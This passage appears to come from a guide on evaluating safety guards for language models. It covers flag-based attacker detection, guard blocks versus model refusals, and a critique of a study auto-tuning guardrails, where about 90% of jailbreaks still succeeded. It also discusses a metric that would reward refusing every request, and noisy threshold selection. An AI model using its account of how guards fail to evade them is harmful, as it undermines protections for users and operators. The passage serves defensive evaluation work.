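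Logging a suspicious request but still answering it doesn't stop that request, but the log can reveal a pattern. If a guard catches 90% of attacks and has a 5% false-positive rate, each independent flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by 18. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, one flag raises that probability to 0.18%, and three independent flags would raise it to about 37%. But a harmless user of an unusual format would trigger the same false alarm every time, so three flags on similar requests may provide little more evidence than one.

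Letting the target refuse is sometimes better than blocking the request. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, adding a guard sharply lowered one of the response scores because the guard blocked dangerous questions before the target could give a refusal suited to the situation. For someone asking about an overdose, a fixed message could be much worse than a refusal that explains the danger and where to get help.

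### Automated tuning

An operator choosing among several thresholds, prompts and guards may want software to search for the best combination. Abdulkadir (2025) tried this in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, a small proof of concept for a master's degree. He added four optional safety instructions and a classifier with three settings to an open 7-billion-parameter model, which gives 48 combinations.

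He first tested all 48 combinations on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 benign requests. Then he ran Optuna, a program that chooses each new trial based on earlier results, for 24 trials with only 10 requests of each kind, and retested the best five on the full sets. The search found combinations about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. None of them worked well, since about 90% of the jailbreaks still succeeded.

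The search minimised a weighted score, with 40% for malware success, 40% for jailbreak success, 10% for delay and 10% for benign requests whose responses the classifier labelled harmful. The last measure was meant to stand in for over-refusal, but it doesn't count refusals. A system that instantly refused every request could therefore get a nearly perfect score, and using a better search program wouldn't fix this.

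The same classifier also acted as both filter and judge, a problem Abdulkadir acknowledges. The results suggest that it was a poor judge. In one setting, the filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or higher with a fixed refusal, yet 44% of malware requests still counted as successful attacks. If the judge used the same cut-off, it must have labelled the fixed refusals as harmful, presumably because of the requests they answered.

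Small samples also make thresholds hard to compare. The "strict" setting blocks at 0.8 and the "mild" setting at 0.5, so "strict" is more permissive and should let more malware requests through. But without safety instructions, these requests succeeded 38% of the time with "strict" and 44% with "mild". That difference is three requests out of 50 and is probably noise.

A search tends to favor settings that scored well because of this noise. Suppose all 24 trials tested equally good settings with a true attack success rate of 44%. With 10 independent requests per trial, the lowest measured rate would average about 15% by luck alone. Reusing the same requests in every trial reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Retesting the best five settings on 50 requests helps, but choosing the winner from that retest makes its score too optimistic again.

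Professional teams can run into the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, choosing the weights that gave the lowest attack success on their test set. For their best pair, equal weights did almost as well, so the choice probably made little difference there.

Holding back a second set of requests, as recommended earlier, avoids most of this. For encoded jailbreaks, that set should also include formats missing from the first, because a configuration can fit both the formats and the requests. Sharma and colleagues similarly tested their guards on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the training data. The search should minimise best-of-suite attack success and reject any configuration that exceeds the operator's limit on benign refusals for any format.
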